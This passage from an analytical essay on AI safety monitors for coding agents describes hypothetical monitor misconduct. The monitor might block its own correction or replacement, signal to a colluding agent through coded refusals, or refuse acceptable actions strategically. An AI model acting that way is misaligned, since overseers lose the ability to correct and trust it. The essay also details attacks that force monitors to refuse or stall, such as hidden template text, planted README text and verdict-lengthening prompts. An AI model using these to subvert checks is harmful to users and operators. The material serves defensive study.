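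The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6 per cent. Auto mode blocked 89 per cent of the same commands, including 800 that the testers had approved. It allowed six that the testers refused, and neither would have stopped the remaining 110. Testers refused about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests, while auto mode's rate did not fall.

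The difference is large, but the setting probably made the testers less careful. The code was not theirs, so they had nothing to lose if a command deleted it. They knew someone was evaluating them, though not for what, and may have assumed the environment was safe. The dangers in the study were also obvious. Anthropic did not report how many harmless commands either side refused, so the comparison covers only how each side handled dangerous ones.

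In a blog post about the study, Willison (2026) agreed that auto mode is better than constant approval requests, but pointed out that 11 per cent of the dangerous commands would still have run. He asked for more independent confirmation. He also doubted that any version could stop an attack in which a package's instructions for running its tests lead the agent to fetch a second, malicious package.

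Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 per cent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work. Vorwerck describes a Gusto engineer who switches out of auto mode and checks each step by hand when he works on live infrastructure.

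Two outside companies tested auto mode against attacks. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic improved the monitor, its miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent, and it also improved on attacks that Anthropic had never received. Trajectory Labs made 720 attempts to divert the agent with planted instructions, and none succeeded against the three Claude models it ran in auto mode. But only 0.09 per cent succeeded against the latest Claude models without the monitor, so most of the resistance came from the models themselves.

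Anthropic ran or commissioned all of these tests, and it published the results to explain why auto mode was becoming the default. The two independent academic tests found smaller benefits, though their designers had deliberately chosen difficult tasks.

### Users who switch the checks off

In June 2026, 25 per cent of interactive Claude Code sessions began in a mode that skips permission checks, according to Anthropic. About half of command-line users had written a rule that allowed certain shell commands, and most of these rules were broad enough to let almost anything run. Users approved 97 per cent of individual permission requests but rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude proposed. People seem to read a plan for a whole task more carefully than one of many requests to run a command.

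The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports earlier Anthropic data showing that new users approved everything automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 per cent. Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI similarly report that frustrated users switch Codex to full access or write overly permissive rules, and that a sizable minority of users inside the company allowed every command beginning with "python".

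These figures cover requests that a person has to answer, not blocks by an AI monitor. Some users may also have had good reason to skip the checks, such as running the agent in an isolated container. But an AI monitor that often returns control to the user would interrupt work in much the same way, and people can switch it off too. The low-risk argument assumes that wrong blocks do little harm and that the monitor is always consulted. These premises are linked because, although each wrong block may require only a retry, enough of them can lead a user to remove the monitor.

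By a rough calculation, a stricter monitor could lose its advantage if about one user in nine switched it off. On Anthropic's 52 overeager actions, the first stage alone, which is the stricter monitor, caught 93.4 per cent, and the full monitor caught 83 per cent. Suppose dangerous actions are spread evenly across sessions, and a share q of users switch off the stricter monitor because of its many wrong blocks, while everyone keeps the full one. The stricter monitor then catches 93.4 × (1 − q) per cent of all dangerous actions, which falls below 83 per cent once q exceeds about 11 per cent.

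## Can an attacker or a fault turn a monitor against legitimate work?

In experiments, outsiders have made AI monitors block harmless work, so the third premise of the low-risk argument, that outsiders cannot trigger blocks at will, does not hold in general. Triggering such blocks can be a denial-of-service attack, which makes a system unavailable to its legitimate users. An attacker can also carry one out by slowing the monitor so much that the agent is stuck waiting for a verdict. Ordinary software faults can have the same effects, and faults in other kinds of security software have already caused outages around the world.

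### Forcing a monitor to refuse

Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024), in *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, studied a chatbot whose monitor screens every request. The user's software adds a stored text, called a prompt template, to each question before sending it. An attacker can try to make the monitor classify every question as unsafe by hiding a short text in the template.

Zhang and colleagues mainly targeted Llama Guard 3, a monitor that Meta publishes openly. A hidden text of about 30 characters made the monitor reject 97.4 per cent of the harmless questions they tested, which covered mathematics, programming, logic and general subjects.

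This attack requires a lot of access. The attacker has to change a file on the user's machine, for example by exploiting a software flaw or tricking the user into installing a malicious template. The attacker also needs a copy of the monitor's weights, the learned numbers that determine its verdicts. Anyone can download the weights for Llama Guard 3, but companies such as OpenAI keep theirs secret. The table shows how well the attack worked when the attacker had less access to the target. The hidden text was always at the end of the request.

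| Target | Attacker's access to the target | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | Weights | 98.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Queries only | 85.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | Queries only | 52.7% |
| GPT-4o | Queries only | 15.5% |
| GPT-4o | None (text developed on Llama Guard 3) | 0.7% |

The two GPT models are chatbots that refuse because of their own training, so their results are weak evidence about a separate monitor. Newer models were sometimes more vulnerable. When the hidden text appeared at a random position, the first version of Llama Guard rejected 53.5 per cent of harmless requests and the third rejected 83.5 per cent.

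Zhang and colleagues also tested attacks by someone who can tamper with a model's training data, such as an insider or a supplier. Training with 20 poisoned examples made GPT-3.5 refuse 77.8 per cent of harmless requests that contained an innocent-looking trigger sentence. GPT-4o refused only 12.5 per cent after the same treatment.

The defences tested on the monitors made the attack less successful but harmed the monitors' performance too much. With two of them, the monitor caught fewer than 30 per cent of harmful requests and flagged more than 10 per cent of harmless ones. Inspecting the template by hand works better, because deleting the hidden text ends the attack. But someone first has to suspect an attack, and a user who gets many refusals may think the monitor is just overcautious, as monitors sometimes are without any attacker.

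An attacker who can edit files on someone's computer could also break the software, but Zhang and colleagues argue that forced refusals are harder to notice. Still, the 97 per cent figure applies to an attacker who has already broken in, so it is weak evidence about what a stranger could do.

### Planted text in files and documents

Nobody seems to have published a repeat of this experiment on the monitors that companies use today. Two papers from 2026 report related attacks that need less access. *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability* (2026) studies chatbots that look up documents before they answer. An attacker can make such a chatbot refuse a harmless question by planting a document, without access to the model's weights. As with GPT-4o, the refusal comes from the chatbot's own safety training.

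The other paper, *From Shield to Target* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026), tested something closer to a monitor for agents. OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, rates the risk of each of its own actions as low, medium or high. In normal use, it rated none of the actions in the test as high-risk. After the researchers planted text in a project's configuration file or introductory README file, the agent gave harmless actions medium and high ratings that would have blocked them. The paper does not report how often this happened. An attacker would only need to get a file into a project that someone else's agent later reads.

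Zhou and colleagues write that Claude Code's auto mode has a similar design. But Anthropic says auto mode's monitor is separate and does not receive tool output, so text in a README that the agent opens should not reach the monitor directly. The monitor does receive the project's standing instructions, so the protection depends partly on who can edit them.

Even a weak attack could disrupt a long task. Suppose planted text raises a monitor's false-positive rate to 15 per cent, and its mistakes are independent. The chance of at least one wrong block in 20 checked actions is then

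1 − 0.85^20 ≈ 96 per cent,

compared with about 8 per cent at the 0.4 per cent rate that Anthropic measured in ordinary use. An attacker who wants to interrupt an agent therefore doesn't need anything like a 97 per cent success rate, provided that the planted text stays in the monitor's input throughout the task.

### Delaying the verdict

Many monitors write an analysis before giving a verdict, and the agent cannot continue until they finish. Zhou and colleagues planted text that made this analysis much longer. Their attacker has no access to the monitor, its instructions or the user's machine, and can only put text where an agent may come across it, such as on a web page or in a shared document.

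The attack text was developed on one openly available monitor and tested on eight models acting as monitors, including that one. In response, the models wrote 13 to 63 times as many tokens as they did for harmless text of the same length. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote 27.7 times as many, whereas six earlier attacks designed to make language models write more lengthened its analysis by at most 20 per cent.

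Zhou and colleagues then attacked four complete agent systems.

| System | Type of agent | Largest increase | Time spent on checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Several cooperating agents | 148 times the delay | Over 12 minutes for one check |
| BrowserGym | Web browsing | 131 times the delay | Almost 22 minutes for one checkout task |
| OpenHands | Coding | 36 times the tokens | Not reported for this case |
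| OSWorld | Operating a desktop computer | 18 times the tokens | About 3 minutes per action, up from 12 seconds |

These are the worst cases, and typical delays were much shorter. In LangGraph, planted text made checks about 10 times slower on average when it was in a tool's output, but only 1.6 times slower when it was in the user's instructions. Healthcare tasks were far more vulnerable than legal ones. Delays also depended on the model used as the monitor. In the browsing test, the average delay grew 27.6 times with GPT-4o-mini, but only 2.8 times with Qwen3.5-9B.

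An attack that lengthens a model's output by a small factor can still cause a long wait, because some models write a lot even without an attack. In the tests outside full agent systems, Qwen3.5-9B's analysis grew by a factor of about 26, compared with 63 for DeepSeek-V3.2, but reached more than 500,000 characters, the longest of any model. Zhou and colleagues warn that more capable models are not a solution, because they may follow the planted text more faithfully.

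The desktop agent's monitor, ShieldAgent, was largely protected from planted text because it had learned to write a brief analysis and then stop. To get the long delay, the researchers also had to force the model to keep writing, which an outsider who can only plant text could not do. Short verdicts are therefore a useful defence. The single-token first stage of Anthropic's monitor has no analysis to lengthen, though the slower second stage might still be vulnerable if an attacker's text could reach it.

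### One document and many agents

A slow check can also hold up agents that never came across the planted text. In one of the LangGraph tests, four agents shared a monitor that handled one request at a time. When one agent passed along the poisoned document, the monitor spent more than 12 minutes on it. The other agents waited between 113 and 146 seconds, and the system completed 23.3 per cent less work.

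The longest poisoned check took as long as almost 150 ordinary ones, which took about five seconds each. The measured loss, less than a quarter of the work, is serious but well short of the paralysis that the paper's summary describes. If a larger company ran many copies of the monitor, one poisoned document would occupy only one copy, so the attacker would need more documents, or one that many agents read.

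In a coding project, a poisoned README may slow every agent that reads it, including those of other programmers, until someone removes it. Zhou and colleagues calculate that checks on a typical OpenHands task would take over 59 minutes instead of about two. They put the cost of producing another version of the text at seven cents.

Filters may miss such text. A widely used detector of planted instructions gave it less than a 0.1 per cent chance of being an attack, because it reads like an ordinary discussion of safety.

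### What happens when time runs out?

The obvious remedy is a time limit, but designers must then decide what happens to an action if the monitor hasn't reached a verdict in time. A fail-open system lets the action go ahead, and a fail-closed system stops it. Zhou and colleagues compared the two on ten online shopping tasks, with a limit of 30 seconds per check.

| Condition | Tasks completed | Checks that ran out of time |
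|---|---|---|
| No attack | 5 of 10 | 0 |
| Attack, fail-open | 6 of 10 | 17 |
| Attack, fail-closed | 3 of 10 | 34 |

When the system failed open, the agent completed a purchase in 11 steps, and 10 of the checks timed out. The agent entered payment details and submitted the order without review. The purchase was legitimate, so nothing went wrong, but the monitor would have missed a fraudulent one too. In the LangGraph tests, where the limit was on the length of the analysis, the monitor eventually let through malicious content that it would normally have blocked.

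When the system failed closed, it stopped 34 of the agent's 55 actions. Ten tasks are too few to conclude much from the difference between three, five and six completed tasks, but blocking more than half of an agent's actions would disrupt almost any job.

A time limit helps other agents that share the monitor. With a limit of 30 seconds, a poisoned document would hold up the queue for about as long as six ordinary LangGraph checks, instead of almost 150. But the limit doesn't settle what to do with the poisoned agent's own action.

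A simple calculation shows why this choice is harder under attack. Let q be the share of actions without a verdict that are harmful, L the loss from letting a harmful action through, and W the cost of stopping a harmless one. Failing closed is cheaper on average if

qL > (1 − q)W.

If the monitor times out because of ordinary network trouble, harmful actions are probably as rare among the unanswered actions as among the rest. Suppose one in 1,000 is harmful. Failing closed, which blocks every unanswered action, is then worthwhile only if a harmful action does more than 999 times as much harm as a needless stop. An attacker who wants to get a harmful action through will delay the monitor just when the agent proposes that action, so a much larger share of the unanswered actions will be harmful. If half of them are, failing closed is better whenever a harmful action does more harm than a needless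 stop. But if the attacker only wants to stop the work, harmful actions remain rare among the unanswered ones, and failing closed blocks the legitimate work as the attacker intended.

Designers rarely know which attacker they face, so a single rule for all actions is likely to be wrong some of the time. They can instead vary the rule by action, so that an agent can read a public web page without a verdict but needs one to send a payment. This limits the worst losses, though an attacker could still hold up every payment.

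Passing an action to a person when the monitor doesn't answer avoids an automatic choice, but people are slower than software and can review only a limited number of requests. The security company ESET warns that attackers could cause delays by steering agents towards actions that need human review. Waymo's stalled cars in San Francisco showed how quickly requests for human review can build up even without an attacker.

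### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's Falcon security software crashed millions of Windows computers. Falcon watches for signs of an attack and can block malicious programs. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a serious error crashes the whole machine.

CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) reports that the company released the update at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later. Computers that were online during this period and received the update crashed. Those that connected afterwards were safe, as were Macs and Linux machines.

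The update contained new rules for detecting attackers' misuse of the channels through which Windows programs communicate. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), rules of this type had 21 fields, but the software that applied them supplied only 20 values. The mismatch had been harmless for months because every earlier rule accepted anything in the last field, but one of the new rules required a particular value there. When the software looked for the missing value, it read past the end of the list in memory and crashed Windows.

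CrowdStrike's checking program missed the error because it was also written on the assumption that there would be 21 values. The company then sent the update to all customers at once instead of trying it on a small group first. It took until 29 July for about 99 per cent of installations of the affected type to come back online.

Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines. The disruption was widespread despite this small share because many of the machines belonged to organisations that run critical services.

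CrowdStrike intended the update to collect data on possible attacks, and the machines crashed before the software could classify any activity as malicious, so the outage was not a case of false positives. Nor is it evidence that AI makes bad decisions, because CrowdStrike distinguishes the update's rules from the AI models in its product.

A faulty update to a shared AI monitor could likewise stop everything that depends on it at once. Security companies are under pressure to release new rules quickly because attackers keep changing their methods, and the operators of AI monitors will be too.

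The damage to the machines themselves mostly does not carry over to AI monitors. A monitor usually runs as a separate program or on another computer, so if it crashes, the agents may stop but people can keep using their machines. Engineers can also restore an earlier version of a central monitor without repairing each customer's computer. That advantage shrinks as companies give agents more work that nobody is ready to take over.

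### A monitor that scored every visitor zero

An outage at Cloudflare on 18 November 2025 is a closer parallel. Cloudflare carries traffic for many websites, and one of its services uses a machine-learning model to score how likely each request is to come from a person. Website owners can use the scores to block bots, so the model and the owners' rules together act much like a monitor.

Cloudflare (2025) traced the outage to a change in database permissions. The change added duplicate entries to a file the model needs, making the file too large for the software that reads it. Customers' websites on Cloudflare's newer system showed error pages. On the older system, the software kept running but gave every request a score of zero, so websites that blocked bots also turned away large numbers of real visitors. The same fault thus stopped the monitor from responding on one system and made it wrongly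 block requests on the other, and an attacker might aim for either failure.

The fault also made repairs harder. Most customers who were not already logged in could not reach their control panel, because the login page relied on another Cloudflare service that had failed. A site owner who wanted to switch off the rule against bots might have been unable to. Cloudflare's engineers first suspected an attack, partly because the network kept recovering and failing again as the system alternated between producing good and bad versions of the file. Traffic was largely back to normal after about three hours.

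Both companies changed how they release updates. CrowdStrike now sends new rules to successively larger groups of machines and lets customers decide when to install them. Cloudflare later built a system that introduces configuration changes gradually, watches for problems and automatically reverses a bad change. Operators of AI monitors could do the same, but this would delay protection against new attacks.

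### How likely are deliberate attacks?

No public report seems to describe anyone outside a laboratory using an AI monitor to stop legitimate work. In the closest documented cases, attackers tried to keep AI scanners from examining malware. ESET found that a script used by the Russia-aligned group UAC-0099 against a target in Ukraine contained text meant to make an AI scanner refuse to continue before it reached the malicious part. ESET also describes a software package whose main file repeated one phrase tens of thousands of times, apparently to use up the amount of text a scanner can process.

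In these cases the attackers wanted the scanner to fail so their own software would get through, and ESET does not report that any of them succeeded. Schneier on Security's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (2026) describes the trick as practical only against scanners that pass a file to a language model without clearly marking it as untrusted. Conventional detection still works. ESET advises companies to treat a missing answer from an AI scanner as a reason for further checks.

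The cases show that some attackers are trying to exploit AI systems' refusal of certain content. Blocking legitimate work the same way would take little effort, at least for attackers who only need to plant text. A competitor might want to slow down a rival's agents, or a criminal might demand money to stop. But most attackers probably have more to gain from stealing data or money, and they can already cause outages with familiar methods like flooding a website with traffic.

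Some attacks may also have gone unnoticed. A programmer whose agent is needlessly blocked three times will probably blame the monitor rather than suspect an attacker, and a slow verdict is easy to mistake for the delay of a busy server. The lack of known cases is therefore only moderate evidence that such attacks are rare. For now, a company that depends on a single monitor has more reason to expect a bad update than an attack of this type.

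## Can a monitor steer outcomes with nothing but refusals?

Refusals give a monitor some control over outcomes, so the fourth premise of the low-risk argument is not strictly true. Each refusal makes the remaining alternatives more likely. If the agent tries again at random, a monitor that seldom blocks cannot make any action much more likely, although it can rule out rare ones. If the agent learns what the monitor accepts, the monitor can change what the agent does even if it never blocks anything.

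### Selection by refusal

Suppose an agent draws each proposal at random from a fixed range of possibilities and draws again after every block, until the monitor accepts one. Let D(x) be the probability that the agent proposes action x, and A(x) the probability that the monitor accepts x. The acceptance rate a, the share of proposals that the monitor lets through, is the sum of D(x)A(x) over all actions. The probability that x is the action that finally takes effect is then

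P(x) = D(x)A(x) / a ≤ D(x) / a,

because A(x) is at most 1. No action becomes more than 1/a times as likely as it was without the monitor.

For example, an agent that needs a software library might choose a particular one 5 per cent of the time. A monitor that accepts 99.6 per cent of proposals can raise this to at most 5.02 per cent. A monitor that accepts only 10 per cent could raise it to 50 per cent by rejecting most of the alternatives. A strict monitor therefore has more power to favour an outcome than a lenient one, although people usually think strictness is safer.

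The same bound appears in a proposal for making AI systems safer by limiting how hard they optimise. A system that always picks the highest-scoring action can do great damage if the score leaves something out. In a paper for a 2016 workshop, Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety research nonprofit, proposed an alternative called a quantilizer. It takes a base distribution of actions, such as those a person might take, ranks the actions by score and picks one at random from the top share q. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of a system meant to cure cancer. Increasing deaths from another disease would reduce cancer rates, but a quantilizer would be less likely to choose this plan because people would hardly ever do it.

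*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) proves that a quantilizer picks any action x with probability at most D(x)/q, where D here is the base distribution. The formula is the same because a monitor that accepts only the top share a of proposals, by any ranking, turns an agent that redraws at random into a quantilizer with q = a.

The bound also applies to expected damage, provided that damage is never negative. According to MIRI, a quantilizer that picks from the top 10 per cent causes at most 10 times as much damage on average as the base distribution, and one that picks from the top 1 per cent causes at most 100 times as much. If an agent's actions cause $100 of damage on average, a malicious monitor that accepts 99.6 per cent of them could not raise the average above about $100.40. This limit covers damage from actions, but not from delays and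 omissions.

### Many small pushes

In a long task the monitor gets to select at every step. If it accepts at least a share a of the proposals at each of k steps, whatever has happened before, no sequence of actions becomes more than

(1/a)^k

times as likely. For a = 0.9 and k = 50 this is about 194. For a = 0.996, which corresponds to the 0.4 per cent of harmless actions that Anthropic's monitor blocked in the company's own test, and k = 200, it is only about 2.2.

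A monitor can reach this limit. Suppose an agent faces 50 decisions in each task and takes the usual option 90 per cent of the time at each decision. It takes the usual option all 50 times in about 0.5 per cent of tasks. A monitor that blocks every departure raises that share to 100 per cent, a 194-fold increase, though on average it blocks no more than one proposal in ten. MIRI likewise warns that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs*, a forum post, extends quantilizers to sequences of decisions under the assumption that costs are independent.

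The acceptance rate has to be high at every step, not just on average. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 decisions, including one about which supplier gets a contract. A monitor that rejects nine in ten proposals at that decision and accepts everything else could make one supplier ten times as likely to win, while its overall acceptance rate stays above 99.9 per cent.

A limit on retries helps here. If the agent may make at most n proposals before a person takes over, and each one has at most a D(x) chance of being x, the monitor can't make any action more than n times as likely. Claude Code's limit of three blocks in a row would hold the supplier's advantage to a factor of three. The limit does not restrict how often a monitor can stop the agent and summon the user.

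### What a lenient monitor can prevent

The 1/a bound limits what a monitor can promote, but a monitor with acceptance rate a can still eliminate any group of actions that together make up no more than 1 − a of the proposals. At an acceptance rate of 99.6 per cent, it can block any kind of action the agent proposes less than once in 250 actions.

An agent's most important actions can be rare. An agent that processes invoices might report one in 1,000 to the finance department as a suspected fraud. A monitor that blocked every report would still accept 99.9 per cent of the agent's actions, but the finance department would never hear about the frauds the agent suspected. An auditor who only counted refusals would find nothing unusual.

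Each refusal leaves a record, so the auditor could catch this by sorting the refusals by what the blocked actions would have done. An agent that quietly decides not to report a fraud is harder to catch, because it leaves no blocked action to examine. But the auditor still needs enough refusals to notice a pattern. If the agent tried to report fraud only once all year, the record would contain one odd refusal among many ordinary mistakes.

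Carey found a similar limit for quantilizers. Taylor's guarantee holds when the things a score leaves out are mostly harms. If actions can also have hidden benefits of any size, only plain imitation of the base distribution has a guarantee, because any other strategy might choose a very valuable action too rarely. In Carey's tests on three simulated tasks, quantilizers did better than systems that maximised a flawed score, but they clearly beat plain imitation in only one.

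### When the agent learns what will pass

The bound also holds only if a refusal doesn't change what the agent proposes next. Real agents do change their proposals. Claude Code's agent, for example, looks for a safer path after a block. The next proposal then comes from a different distribution, so the monitor's acceptance rate no longer limits how far the outcome can move.

Political scientists have studied this situation because legislatures adapt their bills to whoever can veto them. Cameron and McCarty (2004), in *Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining*, review a model that dates back to Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal's work in 1978. Possible policies lie on a line. The status quo is q, the proposer's ideal is c and the veto holder's ideal is p, and each side prefers policies closer to its own ideal. The proposer makes one offer, b. If the veto holder rejects it, the status quo remains.

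The veto holder accepts any offer at least as close to its ideal as the status quo is. If p is greater than q, it therefore accepts every b for which

q ≤ b ≤ 2p − q.

Suppose the status quo is 0, the proposer's ideal is 10 and the veto holder's ideal is 4. The veto holder accepts anything from 0 to 8. The proposer would choose 10 if acting alone but offers 8 to avoid a veto, so the veto moves the outcome by 2 without being used.

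With the same status quo and proposer, other veto holders would get different offers.

| Veto holder's ideal | Offers it accepts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or less | None above 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 to 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 0 to 8 | 8 |
| 5 or more | 0 to at least 10 | 10 |

In this model the veto holder accepts every offer, so 1/a is 1 and the bound for random redrawing would allow no change. Cameron and McCarty conclude that the extent of veto power cannot be inferred from how often vetoes occur. The same applies to an AI monitor if the agent has learned the monitor's rules. The 99 per cent approval rate of OpenAI's monitor, for example, does not show how much the monitor affects what Codex proposes.

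A monitor doesn't need a preferred outcome of its own to have this effect. Suppose an agent that clears out a company's storage would delete 10 terabytes of old files, but the monitor's rules block any deletion above 8. An agent that has learned the rule will propose 8. The designers wanted this if the limit is a sensible precaution, but a mistaken limit would change the agent's proposal in the same way, and the record would contain no block to reveal the mistake.

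The model also shows how weak a veto is. The veto holder with an ideal of 4 gets 8, which it likes no better than the status quo, while the proposer gets most of what it wanted. A veto also can't push the proposer further than the proposer wants to go. If the proposer's ideal were 3 and the veto holder's were 8, the outcome would be 3. Cameron and McCarty cite a study that found this asymmetry in US budgets, where the veto gives a president strong influence over spending when he wants to cut it but much less when he wants to increase it.

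### Refusing an acceptable offer

A veto holder can gain more if the proposer is unsure what it will accept. According to the table, a proposer who believed the veto holder's ideal was 2 would offer 4. A veto holder whose ideal is really 4 would then get what it wants, so it benefits from seeming harder to please than it is.

Cameron and McCarty work through a two-round case. On the scale used above, the status quo is 0, the proposer wants 10, and the veto holder's ideal is either 6 or 2.5. A moderate veto holder, whose ideal is 6, would accept 10, but an extreme one, whose ideal is 2.5, would accept nothing above 5. Suppose the proposer offers 10 first, and would take a veto as proof that it faces the extreme type and then offer 5.

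If the moderate accepts 10, the outcome is 4 away from its ideal. If it vetoes and gets the second offer, the outcome is only 1 away. But with some probability ρ the talks break down after the veto, and the status quo leaves it 6 away. Vetoing is the better choice for the moderate if

(1 − ρ) × 1 + ρ × 6 < 4,

which holds whenever ρ is below 0.6. A proposer who understands this will not simply believe every veto, so the bluff cannot always work. If the proposer already knew the veto holder's preferences, there would be nothing to gain from bluffing, and Cameron and McCarty report that in this case repeated offers lead to the same outcome as a single one.

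A monitor could exploit an agent's uncertainty in this way only if the agent remembered the monitor's refusals. Agents remember them within a session, but many start each new session without those memories, so the monitor's reputation would have to carry over through saved notes, a project's standing instructions or training. Training is probably the strongest of these. If developers train an agent with the monitor in place and blocked tasks earn less reward, the training reinforces whatever the monitor tends to accept.

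### How US presidents use the veto

In the United States, Congress can override a president's veto only with a two-thirds majority in both chambers. In *The Presidential Veto*, Cameron counts 434 vetoes between 1945 and 1992, which affected only about 2 per cent of enactments. But when different parties controlled the presidency and Congress, presidents vetoed as many as 20 per cent of the most important ones.

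Veto threats also seem to matter. In *Testing Formal Theories of Political Rhetoric*, Cameron, Lapinski and Riemann (2000) examined 443 bills from the same period, 106 of which drew a veto threat. Congress gave in completely on 10 of these, made some concessions on 63 and made none on 33, all of which were vetoed. The sample included every vetoed bill above minor importance but only a fraction of signed bills, so concessions were probably more common than these counts suggest. It also left out bills that never passed, so it cannot show how many bills were killed by a threat.

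Later research by Guenther and Kernell (2021), *Veto Threat Bargaining with a Bicameral Congress*, found that veto threats between 1985 and 2016 warded off about half of the provisions they targeted, while comparable provisions that drew no threat were dropped far less often. LSE's *Why President Trump may threaten vetoes on spending bills* (2016) reports a similar result for riders, the policy provisions that legislators attach to spending bills. The chance that Congress removed a rider rose from 18 to 58 per cent when the president threatened a veto.

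Vetoes themselves also bring concessions. Cameron's *Veto Bargaining* (2000) used votes on vetoed bills and their successors to estimate how their content changed, and found that concessions were an important part of the process.

Some vetoes are not part of a negotiation. Gilmour tested whether vetoes happened because Congress was uncertain what the president would accept or because it deliberately passed bills he would veto, to make him look bad to voters. The evidence pointed towards the second explanation. This weakens the idea that vetoes mainly teach Congress what to offer, but it doesn't affect the evidence on threats.

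Nobody can measure the full effect of the presidential veto directly because, as Cameron points out, every president has had one. But the evidence shows that a proposer who anticipates refusals often changes what it proposes. We can't infer much from it about how quickly AI agents adapt, and a strictly veto-only monitor, unlike a president, can't explain what it wants.

### What a refusal gives away

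A refusal can also affect what happens next by conveying information. *Causality Laundering* argues that people wrongly assume a threat ends when a monitor denies an action. An agent that is denied access to a confidential record may infer that the record exists and that someone wants to protect it. The agent can then pass this on in a message that contains no confidential text. A monitor that tracks only where data goes can't detect this leak, because the agent never received any data.

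What an agent learns from one verdict may be harmless, but a series of requests could reveal which records a company protects. An agent that requests fifty files, for example, can learn from the verdicts which of them are off limits. Refusals that include more detail reveal more. Claude Code's agent usually receives a rule name with a block, which also shows what kind of danger the monitor detected. *Causality Laundering* cites experiments in which leading agents inferred from blocks alone that a hidden monitor was present.

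The paper's proposed defence records every denial as an event, alongside the agent's successful actions, and links each denial to the next tool call. The monitor then blocks that call because the denial may have influenced it. This rule is deliberately crude, because nobody can directly observe whether a denial affected the model's reasoning.

The defence stopped all three attacks in a small test, while a simpler monitor that checked only whether data had appeared earlier in the session stopped none. The author built the scenarios by hand, and only one involved information from a denial. The test did not measure false positives or include leading language models. The author acknowledges that the defence will block some harmless calls and miss leaks that come several steps after the denial.

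The defence also makes mistaken blocks more disruptive. If the monitor wrongly blocks a harmless action, it also blocks the agent's retry, because that is the next tool call. Under the rule as the paper states it, the second block is also a denial and affects the call after it, so one mistake could stop the whole session. The paper suggests adjustable time windows as a refinement. Another option is to give the same reply whether a record is protected or doesn't exist, but then the agent gets less help in finding a legitimate alternative.

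### Which effects need a monitor with aims?

A monitor without aims can still push outcomes in one direction. If it fails to recognise software from small projects, it will block that software more often, and agents will end up using products from large companies. An agent can learn to work around a fixed list of rules as easily as around a language model's judgement, and a denial from either can reveal that a protected file exists. In all these cases, the direction comes from the designers' choices, training errors or tampering.

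Other effects require a monitor that pursues a result. Only such a monitor would have a reason to refuse an action it considers acceptable in order to get a better proposal later. It might also demand something unrelated in return for its approval, which works best when stopping would do serious harm. In 2013, for example, Republicans in Congress threatened to withhold an increase in the federal debt ceiling unless it came with entitlement reform. A monitor can state such a demand in an explanation, but not through verdicts alone.

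A monitor and an agent that shared a secret code could also use blocks as signals. If the monitor blocks a share p of actions, each verdict carries at most

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

bits on average. For p = 0.004 this is about 0.04 bits, or 7.5 bits over 200 actions. That would be enough to pick one of about 180 plans that the two systems had agreed on beforehand. The same monitor could make a plan at most 2.2 times as likely if the agent merely redrew at random, so cooperation between the two would make refusals far more powerful. It would also require both systems to have gone wrong in compatible ways.

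A monitor's training affects whether it has an incentive to refuse strategically. If designers reward each verdict only for being correct, the monitor gains no reward by refusing an acceptable action. If they reward the monitor for how the whole task turns out, training might favour refusals that make the agent propose something else, even if nobody intended this. The predictor that Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2026 is meant to answer without trying to influence what happens next. If that works, it would not refuse strategically, but an agent could still adapt to its mistakes.

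Auditors could look for strategic refusals by presenting the same action with different histories. A monitor that refuses an action only when a better offer might follow should accept it more often when no further offer is possible. Since ordinary monitors also give inconsistent verdicts, auditors would have to repeat the test many times.

### A veto over its own replacement

A monitor can block its own correction or replacement if engineers make such changes through an agent it checks. Such changes are rare. If they made up one in 10,000 of the agent's actions, the monitor could block them all and still accept 99.99 per cent of all actions.

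A monitor could block changes to its own rules without any wish to survive. A good monitor should be suspicious of commands that weaken security checks, and OpenAI's agents have weakened their own monitoring. But a command that loosens an overly strict rule may look just like sabotage. A monitor that judges changes by its current rules would tend to accept those that make it stricter and refuse those that make it more lenient. Over several revisions it would block more and more harmless work, because each correction of a wrong block would need approval from the monitor that made the mistake.

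A monitor with aims could go further and select its successor. Suppose an agent keeps proposing new versions at random and the monitor accepts one in ten. Over three replacements, the monitor could make a particular line of successors up to 1,000 times as likely. If the engineers learned what the monitor accepts, they might stop proposing versions it would refuse, and the record would contain no refusals.

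Presidents have similarly used the veto to protect their own decisions. Cameron describes how a president can order a government agency to adopt a policy and then veto any law that would reverse it. In 2008 Congress passed a bill to prohibit waterboarding, an interrogation method widely regarded as torture, which the CIA had used at the president's direction. President George W. Bush vetoed the bill, Congress failed to override him, and the method remained available.

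The power to override a veto limits this kind of protection. In the earlier example, the veto holder with an ideal of 4 held the outcome to 8. If someone with an ideal of 6 could overrule the veto, that person would accept anything up to 12, so the proposer could get its preferred 10. Congress tried to override about half of the regular vetoes that Cameron counted and succeeded in about 45 per cent of those attempts, so roughly three-quarters of the vetoes stood. An engineer who can install a new version without the monitor's approval has a much stronger override power than Congress. But the engineer has to know that something is wrong, and a monitor that also blocked agents' reports about its errors could delay the engineer in finding out.

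## What happens when several monitors can each block?

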